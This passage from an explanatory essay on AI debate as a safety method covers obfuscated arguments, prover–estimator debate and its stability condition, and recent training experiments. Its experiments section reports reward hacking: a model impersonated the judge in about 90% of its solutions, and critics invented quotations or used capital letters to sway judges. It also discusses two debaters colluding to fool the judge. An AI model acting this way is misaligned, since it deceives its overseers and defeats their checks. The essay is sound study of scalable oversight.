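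Under the older debate rules, a critic has to name a flaw or lose. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, this lets a dishonest debater force a draw with an obfuscated argument. Judges could instead put the burden on the author and reject any argument so long and fragile that a flaw might escape both sides. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, says she never doubted that this would keep false arguments out, but worried that it would also reject honest ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision. Rejecting an AI system's unproven assurance that a new reactor is safe causes some delay, whereas a patient could die if judges reject a correct diagnosis.

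Penalties have a similar problem. Suppose winning a debate is worth one point and the judge catches 5% of false arguments. Lying stops paying only if the penalty for getting caught is more than 19 points:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

If the judge also wrongly condemns 5% of true arguments, the same penalty deters honest argument as much as lying. Penalties therefore help only if the judge condemns a larger share of lies than of true arguments. A good record on questions the judge can check is some evidence of honesty, but a dishonest person can build one too, as Jia Tan did before planting the xz back door.

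Forcing debaters to disclose every step works well for arguments of moderate length. In doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, the author writes out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, and the critic points to one that is wrong. An honest debater can always win, and the judge looks at only a few steps. But an AI system may reach its answer through shortcuts that it learned from a huge amount of data and that a human cannot follow. If its reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a human, the full argument has a million steps. Writing out only the disputed step would reduce this to 2,000, but that again requires the critic to know which step to dispute.

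Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and debate only the rest. Someone would still have to confirm that each Lean statement matches what the debaters mean. Most claims about medicine, law or a company's plans have no exact formal statement, so formal checking would cover only part of many arguments.

Limits on length keep a debater from winning by volume, but they do little against obfuscation, because a debater can spread a long argument over many short turns. Length limits can also hurt the honest side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that their word limits may have prevented critics from explaining subtle errors.

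Waiting helped with Dulac's proof, but it took fifty-eight years, and an AI system in training can't learn from a debate until there is a verdict. Developers could save the debates and have better models check them later, but by then people might have relied on the trained system for years.

### What changes when the debaters are machines

Some remedies work better on AI systems than on people. Barnes and Christiano could not copy a human debater, so they needed a teammate to answer questions about an ambiguous word. With an AI debater, they could save a copy when it makes a statement and question that copy later, without revealing which part of the argument was under attack. Developers can also repeat a debate many times with different judges, and an AI critic does not become exhausted as the referees of Hales's proof did.

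Developers can choose the debaters as well as the rules. If one model plays both sides, the critic knows as much as the author, which was not true of Mochizuki's critics or Enron's investors. Irving calls this essential in a reply to a reader of his post with Brown-Cohen, where he says the critic should be similar to the author and able to see the author's thoughts or the information it is working from. A much stronger author could make arguments that the critic could not answer.

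Using the same model also has a drawback, because the critic may overlook the same mistakes as the author or fail to report mistakes it does notice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a summary of the word-limit experiment for general readers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both systems try their hardest to win. Two systems that already shared a bad aim could agree to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore want to use debate early in training, before systems have such aims.

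In most of the human cases, someone could eventually understand the argument well enough to say what was wrong. Immerman and Tao did this for Deolalikar's proof, and Baggerly and Coombes for the Duke gene signatures. If AI systems surpass every available expert, no human will be able to do the same for their arguments.

Arguments will also take almost no effort to make. A human fraudster may have time to prepare one false set of accounts, but an AI system in training tries enormous numbers of arguments, and the rewards strengthen whatever convinces the judge. If judges have a consistent weakness, training will tend to favor arguments that exploit it. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated cheerful claims as more probable than gloomy ones. Irving replied that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if the debate worked perfectly. He was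 particularly concerned about AI safety research, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

### Putting a price on every step

Prover–estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require the critic to find the false step.

1. One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks its answer into a few subclaims.
2. The other debater, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
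3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a human can judge the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of an error, with more points for bigger errors. When it is wrong, it loses points to the estimator. In the middle rounds nobody yet knows the truth, so the rules score the estimator on whether its new probabilities agree with the probability it gave before.

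Suppose the prover gives ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator says that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that a certain subclaim deserves a higher probability, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but the tenth time it loses 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

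The prover also gets zero if it bets the other way. So it gains nothing by hiding the flaw, even though neither side knows where the flaw is. An honest prover can guarantee itself a small positive reward, so training should favor honesty.

That guarantee depends on a condition called stability. If each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of them did, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, which makes ρ equal to 4. A 0.1% chance of error in each study then gives at most a 0.4% chance that the claim is wrong. In a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, so with a 0.1% chance of error in each step, the chance that the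 proof fails could be as high as 100%.

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a sound 1,000-step proof. It would call the theorem false, give each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and claim that exactly one step fails. Each probability is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the honest prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of them. An honest estimator facing an obfuscated argument would give the same numbers. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. In effect, it puts the burden of proof on the author only when the argument is fragile.

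Mathematicians also prefer proofs that don't depend on every detail. The networks that Viteri and DeDeo found in human proofs reach the same claims by several routes, and Hales's proof still held after hundreds of small corrections. But mathematicians will accept a fragile proof if someone has checked it carefully enough. Barnes notes that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct, so Lean would be a useful companion to the protocol.

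No one knows how many other questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they do not establish how often such evidence can be found. They expect the condition to fit empirical science and legal disputes, where people weigh many uncertain facts. A criminal case with five good witnesses would fit it better than one that depends on a long chain of inferences from a single fingerprint.

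The theory also proves only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers at every stage, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The proof's upper bound on the compute the estimator needs also rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can offer only a few. Barnes admires the work but does not think it solves the examples from 2020.

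The main theorem had a hidden flaw in the paper's first version, which defined stability using the probability that a subclaim is true given the others, instead of its overall probability of being true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. They are now coauthors of the paper, which the group revised in July 2026.

### What the experiments have tested

Kenton and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of debate as a training method. They trained a Google AI model on competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

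When the model had no opponent, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a second copy of the model as critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near that peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

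The critics argued less well than the results suggest. Without word limits, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Even with limits of up to 150 words, they used bold type and capital letters to insist that small points were fatal. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critics often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a rebuttal from the first debater partly made up for the weaker judge.

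Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because they would discard it after training and keep only the model that solves the problems. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. The comparison is fair as long as the judge keeps rewarding correct solutions, but training puts less pressure on a critic to learn to find subtle flaws if it can win by writing in capital letters.

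In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. A critic that knows an answer is wrong may still lose, like the homeowner whose builder denies counting a wall twice.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without any training. A critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution to a coding, logic or mathematics problem. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in five of eight tests, mainly by helping it reject wrong solutions. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. For one pair of models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Rebuttals after the first round of criticism added little, so the results are not evidence that debaters can follow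 a long argument down to one false step.

Only one of these experiments used prover–estimator debate, and its result was discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model on questions about long reading passages. The model had about a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading systems. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and say that small scale is not the whole explanation. But a model this small may have been too weak to break down a claim sensibly, and they trained the estimator on verdicts from a stronger AI system instead of on the protocol's own rewards. The result suggests that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but it is weak evidence about how capable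 models would behave.

None of these experiments gave the debaters false arguments known to contain a flaw that neither side could find, so they do not show how often such arguments would win. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, which had left researchers with little practical work on it. He hoped for more trials with people and for sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

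Barnes would like to see well-trained human judges who spend a long time on each debate. She would ask whether they reach the right answer almost every time, not whether they beat another method by a statistically significant margin. A method that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% could easily show a significant improvement and still be useless for approving a dangerous experiment.

Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, has suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the book but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could then defend the wrong answer with a proof that differs from the book's but is correct at every step.
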